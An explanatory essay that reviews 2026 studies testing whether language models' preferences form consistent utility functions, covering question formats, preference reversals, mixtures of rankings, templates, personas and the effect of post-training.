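If a utility function describes what a model values, it should fit the model's answers to more than one kind of question. Suppose someone values one flight at $60 more than another. The difference should stay at $60 whether the question calls for two prices or for the discount that would make the flights equally attractive. Researchers ran several tests of this kind in 2026, and in most of them no single utility function fit all the answers.

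A misfit would be consistent with coherent arbitrariness if the overall level of the answers shifted, but not if the order of similar options changed or the answers fit no order at all.

### Two ways to ask about a flight

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare, and had the models judge that person's preferences rather than their own. Some prompts asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others gave two options with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

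The answers should satisfy this condition:

price change = (WTP for second − price of second) − (WTP for first − price of first).

Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a slow flight and $460 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $350 and the fast one $380. She would gain $50 from buying the slow flight and $80 from buying the fast one, so the fast flight could cost $30 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model also answers $30 when asked directly how much more the fast flight could cost, its answers are consistent. If it answers −$20, meaning that the fast flight would have to become $20 cheaper, the gap is $50, or about 14 percent of the average ticket price. She would then book the fast flight based on the model's first answers, but the slow one based on its answer of −$20.

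Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, each time in a fresh context. The questions formed nine groups, one for each pairing of three descriptions of a person with three types of good. Within each group, Ford and colleagues assigned each item a dollar value, choosing the values that together best fit the model's average answers. The remaining misfit was too large to be chance in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B.

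The table shows the typical size of that misfit, in dollars and as a share of the listed prices. The last two columns compare answers to the two kinds of question directly, counting how many of 48 pairs of offers had answers that clearly disagreed and how many had answers that clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreed | Favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
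| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 40 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 20 | 1 |

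An error of 2 to 6 percent on flights and apartments might not matter much to someone using a booking assistant. The errors on hotels are much larger, but the hotel questions were also stranger. The three rooms differed only in their star rating, and each was priced at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so one offer was a half-star room for $1,000. Ford and colleagues warn against reading the table as a controlled comparison between types of goods.

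In most of these failures, the two formats disagreed about how much better one offer was, not about which was better. This is somewhat like coherent arbitrariness, although the form of the question changed rather than an irrelevant number. A closer match would require all the prices in one format to be too high or too low by the same factor. If a model doubled every WTP in the example, to $800 and $920, the consistent price change would rise from $30 to $90, and the test would detect a gap. But unrelated errors on different flights would also produce gaps, and Ford and colleagues did not check whether one scaling factor per format would remove them.

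The test also can't detect an arbitrary constant added to every valuation. If a model added $100 to every WTP, the fast flight would still be worth $60 more than the slow one, so the answers would pass.

A second test used only questions about pairs of offers. If the price change is $40 between offers A and B, and $25 between B and C, it should be $65 between A and C. The direct answer differed clearly from the sum in 6 percent of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but the direct answer and the sum almost never favoured opposite offers. In a small extra experiment covering only four changes, such as a shorter journey, Ford and colleagues divided each change into more and more steps. gpt-oss-120B's sum differed from its direct answer by an average of 8 percent of the price with two steps and 36 percent with 16. Rounding could explain part of this, because small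 errors in the same direction add up. A difference between question formats can't explain it, because the format stayed the same throughout.

Breaking the consistency condition isn't always a mistake, because the condition assumes that an extra $10 matters equally to the traveller however much she is already spending. That is false for someone with a strict budget. Only models answered the questions, so we don't know whether they were less consistent than the travellers they were standing in for.

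### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Changing the question's format can also reverse a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the Las Vegas gamblers often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher selling price on the long shot.

A preregistered 2026 experiment tested for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs, each with a safer bet and a riskier one. For every pair, one prompt asked which bet the model preferred, and two others asked for selling prices, one for each bet. Each prompt ran ten times in fresh contexts, at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting.

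Since a model never chose and priced in the same context, the experiment measured how often a randomly picked choice would disagree with randomly picked prices. Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer bet, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet got the higher price. Then

disagreement = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

If a model chose the safer bet 80 percent of the time but priced it higher 35 percent of the time, its choices and prices would disagree in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 percent, of cases.

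Randomness alone can produce high disagreement. A model that picked the safer bet at random half the time in both formats would disagree with itself 50 percent of the time, even though its tendency was the same in both. The results therefore also include the smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers, which is the distance between c and v. This distance is zero for the random model and 45 points for the other.

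| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

When the models' choices and prices disagreed, the direction familiar from human subjects was four to five times as common as the other. The two directions would have been equally common if the models had favored each type of bet as often when choosing as when pricing. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was plainly better than the other, so they could read the bets correctly.

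More reasoning reduced the total by about 18 points but the smallest possible disagreement by only 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from steadier answers, not from prices and choices moving closer together. Answers at the highest setting were also about ten times as long on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. It also can't rule out that the models had learned the reversal from descriptions of the human studies. The experiment's author calls the write-up a work in progress.

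The models' answers may be consistent within each format, but which of two bets they rank higher depends on the format. An arbitrary dollar scale can't explain this, because rescaling both selling prices would leave their order the same. People's reversals have the same structure, so this failure is human-like, but it isn't an example of coherent arbitrariness.

### Seven tiers and an alligator

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* came from choices between outcomes of all kinds, not only ones with dollar amounts, like bets and flights. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether those choices respond sensibly when one of the outcomes improves. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. A presentation of the study by MINT, the researchers'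 lab, gives the example of a person being happy for ten minutes. Its seven versions, including the original, range from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

When models compared two tiers of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. The rate is high partly because the researchers kept only the outcomes for which GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order. But it still shows that the models could tell which tier was better when they saw both.

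The models then compared each tier with 30 fixed alternatives, answering 20 times for each pair. A model should choose a better tier over the same alternative at least as often as a worse one. When GLM-4.5-Hybrid compared the seven tiers of happiness with saving one alligator from death, it chose happiness less often at the fourth tier than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. Across 16 versions of the models, an average of only 59.5 percent of these seven-step sequences were monotonic, meaning that the rate never fell as the tiers improved. The average is 62.8 percent without a base model that scored 10.1 percent, which the 97.3 percent figure also excludes.

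A sequence can fail this test without containing a cycle. Suppose a model chooses the third tier over the alligator in 18 of 20 answers and the fourth tier over it in 16 of 20. The rate has fallen, but both tiers still beat the alligator, so one ranking fits all the choices. A cycle occurs only if the rate falls from above half to below half, so that the third tier beats the alligator, the alligator beats the fourth tier, and the fourth tier beats the third. The 59.5 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases.

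Noise can also cause failures, because losing one answer out of 20 is enough to fail. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring tiers were 45 and 55 percent, 20 independent answers at each tier would put them in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. The researchers used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so noise probably has a smaller effect than this. Most sequences still went broadly the right way, and on average the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93 percent of the variation in a sequence.

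A model can also pass by ignoring the tiers. If it chooses the alligator every time, its rate is zero at all seven tiers and never falls. It helps to look at how many sequences had a statistically clear trend:

| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
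| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more monotonic, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that it helps coherence more than model size does. But in all six models, it also reduced the share of sequences with a clear trend. Some of the gain in monotonicity may therefore come from models picking the same side at every tier. Claude Opus 4.6 has the most monotonic sequences but also the fewest with a clear trend, so it is hard to call it the most coherent model in the table.

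GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. This is evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with capability, but it comes from one family of models, and the measure gives higher scores for insensitivity.

The share of monotonic sequences also varied by topic. With reasoning on, it was 89 percent for lives and species and 39 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about freedom in their training text. Another possibility is that the freedom outcomes were closer in value to the alternatives, so small variations in the answers could more easily cause a reversal.

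Models' answers followed the order of the tiers much more reliably when they could see the difference between two tiers than when each prompt showed only one and they had to judge how good it was. People have the same trouble with attributes that are hard to evaluate alone, such as the number of jobs a political candidate would bring. But under coherent arbitrariness, something irrelevant would make all seven tiers of happiness look better or worse relative to the alligator without changing their order. A shifted scale can't explain why a better tier sometimes did worse than the one below it.

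### Several rankings in one model

A model's inconsistent choices may come from a single ranking plus noise, or from several rankings, each used some of the time. Suppose a model answers from the ranking A > B > C a third of the time, from B > C > A a third of the time, and from C > A > B a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

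Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a driverless car should sacrifice, the larger American city, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

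Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with noise could explain the choices, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. They measured how far the models fell short of this and simulated the shortfall that noise alone would produce. They rejected a single noisy ranking in nearly all cases. Holding the wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove the excess over the simulated shortfall. This excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless car dilemmas.

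The test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, but the version of Thurstone's model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A has an average score of 1.2 and a spread of 1.6, B has 1.0 and 0.8, and C has 0 and 0.6. The model predicts that A beats B 54 percent of the time, B beats C 84 percent of the time, and A beats C only 76 percent of the time. These probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though they come from one fixed list of average scores. The rejection therefore doesn't directly apply to Mazeika and colleagues' fit.

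A full cycle is stronger evidence, because neither version of the model can produce one. In one example, gpt-oss-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings a model was using by fitting a mixture to its answers. The mixture treats each answer as either a coin toss or the result of applying Bradley and Terry's formula to one of up to five sets of scores, chosen at random. They reported the result as an effective number of rankings. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

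| Model | Driverless car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The asterisks mark estimates that did not settle properly and so are less reliable. The values of 4.9 are also doubtful because they are close to the limit of five and the method worked less well on artificial data with five rankings.

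One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases. Gemma 3 12B needed only one for half-lives, jokes and populations, and Gemma 4 31B for half-lives, populations and the driverless car. The others were OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and Qwen 3.6 35B on jokes. The driverless car is the only moral task among the eight. A single ranking can still be a bad one, and Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models used one for half-lives because they knew too little to have competing answers.

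The choices in these eight cases still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulated noise did. The mixture found only one ranking there, so something other than multiple rankings must explain the violations. The amount of noise may differ between items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise could also affect related items together.

Mixtures improved predictions overall. The researchers hid all the answers for one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on half-lives and the driverless car. They did not compare it with a Thurstone model with unequal spreads, so we don't know how much of the gain that model would also achieve.

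Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose members hold different values, but the factual tasks suggest that some of the rankings differ for other reasons. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Some of the rankings may also reflect particular wordings of the question, because the researchers fitted the mixture to answers from all four wordings together, including some that told the model to play a role.

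These failures concern the order of a model's preferences. If the mixture account is right, each ranking is coherent, but which one a model uses is partly arbitrary, somewhat as a student's prices depend on her first answer. The student's later prices stay consistent with that answer, but a model that gets each question in a fresh context can switch rankings between questions, so its answers may not agree with each other.

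### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

Every choice in the last two experiments was forced. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer that two options were equal or that the answer depended on the context. The questions covered 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Some asked in the abstract which of two values mattered more. Others described one of 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action served different values. The researchers ranked the values from each kind of question and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

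When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48 and 100 percent of the time. The effect on the correlation depended on where the researchers allowed them:

- With forced choices throughout, the correlation varied widely between models. It was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- With neutral answers allowed only in the abstract questions, it rose for most models, and reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
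- With neutral answers allowed everywhere, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings. The rise in the second case makes sense if many forced choices between abstract values reflect weak preferences, which add noise. In the third case, some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so the rankings rested on the few choices that remained, and the fall doesn't mean that models acted against their stated values.

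The answer options also affected whether consistency appeared to grow with capability. More capable models had higher correlations when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (0.58 across 16 models), but capability and correlation were not significantly related under the other two arrangements.

This failure concerns format, and it raises the question of whether the model has a complete preference order. Coherent arbitrariness poorly describes a model with no general view on truthfulness and privacy, because the model has no definite valuation for an anchor to shift. But a model may also answer "it depends" out of habit, because developers often train models not to take sides. Such a model could give neutral answers and still have fairly stable tendencies when it has to act.

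The format can affect consistency in simpler decisions too. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 spend 100 points on two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. They did this with investments, payments at different times, payments to oneself and a stranger, and food, and for each they checked whether any utility function could explain all 25 purchases.

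Suppose meat costs 1 point per unit and tomatoes cost 2, and a shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. Later the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time, she spent 100 points when the bundle she chose on the other occasion would have cost only 80, so her choices contradict each other and fail this test. Her consistency score would be 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore savings of up to 20 percent.

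GPT-3.5 scored higher on consistency than a sample of 347 Americans. But its score fell significantly when Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the model could afford the same bundles. It also fell when they offered 11 fixed bundles instead of a free choice. The size of these effects in such an old model is weak evidence about current ones, but the kind of failure is still informative. The new wording made the model's purchases less consistent with one another, whereas an anchor might have moved it to a different but equally consistent set.

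### Do preferred outcomes work as rewards?

A utility function that fits a model's answers to every kind of question might still reveal little about how the model behaves in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices, then tested whether the models did better work for outcomes they ranked higher. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing which outcome went with each.

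If the utilities worked as incentives, models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked highly. Those entries won 51.2 percent of the time (95% interval: 48.7 to 53.6 percent), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

The models could write better entries, and the judges could tell when they did. A direct appeal to make an effort produced the better entry 77 percent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61 percent of the time. What the sponsor would fund could also affect quality. Entries written for a sponsor that would fund something harmful beat entries written without a sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

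A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still write equally well for all of them, as a translator can do careful work for clients she dislikes, so this result doesn't bear on the order or scale of the utilities. Developers also train models to be helpful whatever the task, which would weaken any effect of the reward. A model may also not take a fictional sponsor's promise seriously, although the harmful outcomes did make a difference.

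The finding therefore shows only that the fitted utilities did not work as incentives in this setting, not that they are meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Recommending a donation is much more like the original forced choice than writing a better essay, so a fitted utility function may predict some decisions without affecting how hard a model tries.

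## Can a transitive ranking be read as a fixed utility?

The case for reading a model's ranking as a fixed utility function has four steps:

1. The model's choices are transitive, or nearly so.
2. Some utility function therefore fits them.
3. That function describes what the model values, so it should also fit the model's answers to other kinds of question.
4. The model acts on it.

Deriving a utility function from transitive choices is mostly mathematics, and Andrews (2026) sets out several theorems for doing so in *Revealed Rationality*. One of them, Afriat's theorem, applies to purchases like those of the shopper buying meat and tomatoes. Some utility function explains all her purchases if and only if they don't contradict each other.

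The theorem doesn't identify a particular utility function. A shopper who spends her whole budget on meat at every price she faces never contradicts herself, and neither does one who buys only tomatoes. More than one function fits even the first shopper's choices. Tomatoes may be worth nothing to her, or they may be worth a little but were never cheap enough for her to switch.

Andrews also points out that if a set of choices passes these tests, no further test of the same choices can show that the chooser was irrational. We therefore need to ask new questions to learn whether a utility function describes anything beyond the choices it came from.

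Predicting held-out answers provides some evidence of a fixed utility, but a score can predict most choices well even when the model repeatedly violates the order that the score implies. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to part of their data and used it to predict the rest. For a base version of GLM-4.5, predictions improved for 99 percent of outcomes when the formula accounted for how good each version of an outcome was. Yet only 10.1 percent of that model's seven-step sequences were free of reversals.

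### Consistent answers without a memory

The people in the 2003 experiments could keep their answers consistent by remembering them, but a model that gets each question in a fresh context can't. If it made up each answer independently, its choices would contain many cycles, so a transitive ranking must come from something all the queries share.

It isn't simply the way language models work. Before answering, a model gives every possible next word a score. If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers, with scores a and b, then

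P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

This is Bradley and Terry's formula, so any single answer is consistent with a random utility model. But a and b are scores for letters, and the model computes them from the whole prompt. A kayak could add a lot to its letter's score when the alternative is a mug and very little when it is a horse. For a ranking to exist, each outcome has to contribute roughly the same amount whatever the alternative is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms of random utility as restrictions to test because they do not follow from the architecture.

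The queries all use the same model weights, which could store stable values but also many other things. For example, one ranking was enough to explain Gemma 3 12B's answers about city populations. The model had learned something about cities and reported it fairly consistently, which doesn't show that it wants some cities to be larger than others. A model could also learn from human writing how people usually rate kayaks and asteroid impacts, and report that just as consistently.

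There is some evidence that models learn their rankings from training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across model families, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. They also argue that these utilities are more than an ordinary data bias, because a model could use them to make decisions. That is reasonable, since people also learn their values from others. A ranking learned from text can still be a set of values, but a model's ability to report the ranking isn't enough to make it one.

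The ranking could also belong to a persona, a character the model plays. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer their usual questions as various American politicians by adding a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" to the prompt. The utilities for the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The model's weights were the same throughout, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to produce very different utilities.

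A chatbot whose prompt assigns it no persona still has a default one, the helpful assistant that its developers created in post-training. Because that persona is present in every ordinary query, consistent answers would show that the assistant is a consistent character, but not what the same model would prefer in another role.

### Rankings that come from training

Developers can quite easily change a model's ranking, and with it the model's utility function, through post-training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger language model played the members. On questions outside the training set, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. This generalisation counts against the idea that the model memorises answers one at a time.

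Developers usually shape a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply people will choose, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically gives each reply a single number, so its ranking is transitive even if the people's choices contained many cycles.

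Raters may not have had settled preferences to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often construct their answers on the spot, especially when they judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support. When they removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

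These figures don't show that the discarded ratings were meaningless, since inconsistent raters might also hold different values from the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, particularly when one reply is clearly better. But they point out that a random utility model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all. Suppose a rater picks reply A 75 percent of the time. She may mildly prefer it, or she may have no view and pick A every time it comes first and half the time when it comes second. The reward model would learn the same score in either case.

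Human feedback could therefore turn partly arbitrary judgements into an orderly ranking. This resembles what happened to the students' prices in 2003, except that here a single scoring rule imposes the order without relying on anyone's memory. It is unclear how much this ordering affects a model's choices between outcomes such as kayaks and carbon taxes, because the raters judged only replies.

Developers could also train for coherence directly, as Andrews proposes. They would generate shopping problems, record what the model buys, and penalise it by 1 minus its consistency score. The shopper who scored 0.8 would have a penalty of 0.2. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's purchases are with each other.

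A similar penalty works for probabilities. If a model assigns a 60 percent chance to both rain and no rain, someone could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents. It would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together always return $1. The guaranteed loss measures how incoherent the model is, and training can reduce it. Andrews cites work by Betz and Richardson in which self-training made language models' probabilities more coherent.

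Andrews says that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model serves. The shopper who buys only meat would have a penalty of zero, and so would a model with perfectly consistent but terrible values. He presents the penalties as a supplement to other training methods.

If developers penalize inconsistency in training, transitive choices will become weaker evidence of underlying values, because training will have rewarded transitivity itself. The penalty might also preserve arbitrary preferences. It pushes the model to make its answers consistent without favoring any particular consistent set, so the model may settle on whichever set is closest to where it started. Imprinting would similarly make a person's prices consistent with an arbitrary starting price.

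### One prompt behind every answer

The queries in a typical experiment share the same weights, persona and template, which is the fixed wording around the two options. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, ask about the implied state of the world. If such wording favours some kinds of outcome, it does so in every query.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the phrase "state of the world" adds 1.5 to the score of every public event and nothing to the score of anything the model receives:

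| Outcome | Score without the phrase | Score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives $500,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Global poverty falls by 10 percent | 2 | 3.5 |
| The model receives a kayak | 1 | 1 |
| Biologists discover a new species | 0 | 1.5 |

Without the phrase, the model ranks the money first, then the fall in poverty, the kayak and the new species. Adding the phrase changes the order to the fall in poverty, the money, the new species and the kayak. Both rankings are transitive because each column gives every outcome one score. The money still ranks above the kayak, and the fall in poverty still ranks above the new species. But the two kinds of outcome have shifted relative to each other, which reverses two of the six comparisons.

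The template is an anchor common to all the answers. If researchers use the same template for every pair, no transitivity check or held-out test can detect its effect, however many pairs they ask about. It works like the scale in the model of prices and cash, which shifted goods relative to money without changing the order of the goods.

A template distorts the ranking only when it favours some outcomes over others, since adding the same amount to every score changes no choice. Researchers can't measure a model's preferences without a template, because a forced choice needs some wording. Ariely and colleagues could leave out the anchor for one group, but here researchers can at best compare several templates.

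Mazeika and colleagues varied how they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long records of software engineering work. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations, which is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording.

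However, two sets of scores can be highly correlated even when there is a large shift between categories. Suppose half of the outcomes are public events and half are gifts to the model, with the same average and spread of scores in both halves. If a new wording raises the score of every public event by half a standard deviation, the old and new scores will still have a correlation of about 0.97.

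A shift of that size could greatly change an exchange rate. In the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues used, raising one good's curve by d multiplies its exchange rate by exp(d / a), where a is the slope. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the slope is 0.2, a shift of half a standard deviation changes a rate of one to one into about twelve to one. With a slope of 1, the new rate would be only about 1.6 to one. The correlations are therefore much better evidence for the broad order of the outcomes than for any particular exchange rate.

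All these variations also kept the same task, a forced choice between two described outcomes. A model might read "prefer" as a question about what most people would consider better, whatever the language or labels. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem in human raters. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent ratings of the wrong thing, so repeating the question can't reveal the misreading.

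### Four readings of a consistent ranking

The evidence for a fixed utility function goes beyond transitive choices. Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict utilities from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to those choices. These models' internal activity therefore contains information about an outcome's rank before they have anything to compare it with.

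They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Inferring a fixed utility from a ranking requires testing it on new questions like these, and the fitted utilities predicted the answers reasonably well.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also supports the link with capability in more recent models. It compares 20 models and finds fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 for choices based on Quora questions. These results make it hard to dismiss the rankings as noise. But a probe might be detecting how people usually rate an outcome, just as another probe might detect a city's population, rather than the model's own utility. A model that saves the painting most people would save could also be reproducing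 those common ratings.

A second possibility is that models construct a preference at each query. They could still be consistent if the prompts were similar enough, just as a calculator gives the same answer to 17 × 23 every time without storing it, because it applies the same procedure to the same input. We would then expect a model's answers to keep a consistent order under one template but not when the question changed, which is roughly what happened when researchers switched between asking for choices and asking for prices.

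This reading also fits the cases where models' choices are inconsistent. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose decisively in each comparison, but their choices didn't always form a consistent ranking. They suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to its framing. This view doesn't easily explain why so much of the ranking stays the same when the questions are translated or reworded. If a model constructs its preferences each time but always reaches the same result, those preferences are hard to distinguish from stable values.

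Some models may mix several rankings because they learn from the writing of millions of people who disagree. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers about the driverless car. The largest group of rankings, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favored doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, which broadly matched that of the largest human group (a rank correlation of 0.68).

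The test by Wasson and colleagues counts against this explanation, at least for moral principles. In any one ranking of x, y and z, one or two of these three statements are true: x is above y, y is above z, and z is above x. For any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three statements therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Every mixture of the kind that Chawla and colleagues fitted satisfies this rule, including the coin tosses. But only 13 of the 60 sets of moral choices were compatible with any mixture. The test allows no margin for small deviations, and a preference for one position could cause some failures, so the result doesn't rule out mixtures as an approximation.

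Averaging can also make a mixture appear where there was none. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 in one set of questions, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in another. They add up to 2.3 and 0.7, so both sets fail. But each probability averages 0.5 across the two sets, so the averages add up to 1.5 and pass. Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini, which failed the test on all 12 of its sets but passed when the researchers pooled them. Chawla and colleagues also pooled different wordings, and they acknowledge that the only evidence so far for their separate rankings is the choices themselves. They suggest looking for the rankings in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

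The remaining possibility is that the ranking is an artefact of measurement. Forced choices make every model appear to have complete preferences, averaging over option order hides answers that depended on that order, and a shared template can affect how high whole categories rank. The trend toward coherence in more capable models may also partly reflect weaker position bias. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models with a strong bias toward one position were more likely to have cycles. Excluding them only slightly weakened the correlation between cycles and capability for the Quora questions, to −0.60. But for a set of professional tasks called GDPval, the correlation was only −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which chance could easily explain.

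However, an artefact such as a bias toward "A" doesn't explain why a model ranks outcomes similarly in Korean and Spanish, or why an outcome's rank is detectable when the model sees it alone.

At present, the best explanation seems to be that models have stable information about which outcomes are better, learned mostly from people, and construct finer comparisons from this information and the prompt. A fixed utility function is then a fair approximation for clear comparisons of similar things, but wording and measurement probably have a large influence on close calls between very different things. Multiple rankings may also explain some of the answers in some models and tasks, but the evidence for them is weaker.

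### What each claim has to survive

The stronger the claim about a model's utilities, the more changes the ranking has to survive:

| Claim | What to change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks these outcomes in this order under this prompt | Repeat the question, swap the options, ask about new pairs | The more frequent choice |
| It has a stable order within a category | The wording, the language, the alternatives and the form of the question | The order |
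| It would trade ten of one good for one of another | All of these, and how much the prompt emphasises each good | The quantities at which its choice switches |
| The utilities belong to the model and not to a persona | The role in the prompt | The order and the switching points |
| The utilities guide its behaviour | Replace descriptions of outcomes with actions that bring them about | Which outcome it chooses or works toward |

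Existing studies support the first claim for many models, except for sets like those in which the order of the options reversed the ranking. They partly support the second. Models nearly always recognise the better of two versions of the same outcome, and their rankings mostly survive translation and rewording. But the better version sometimes does worse than the other when each is compared with an unrelated alternative.

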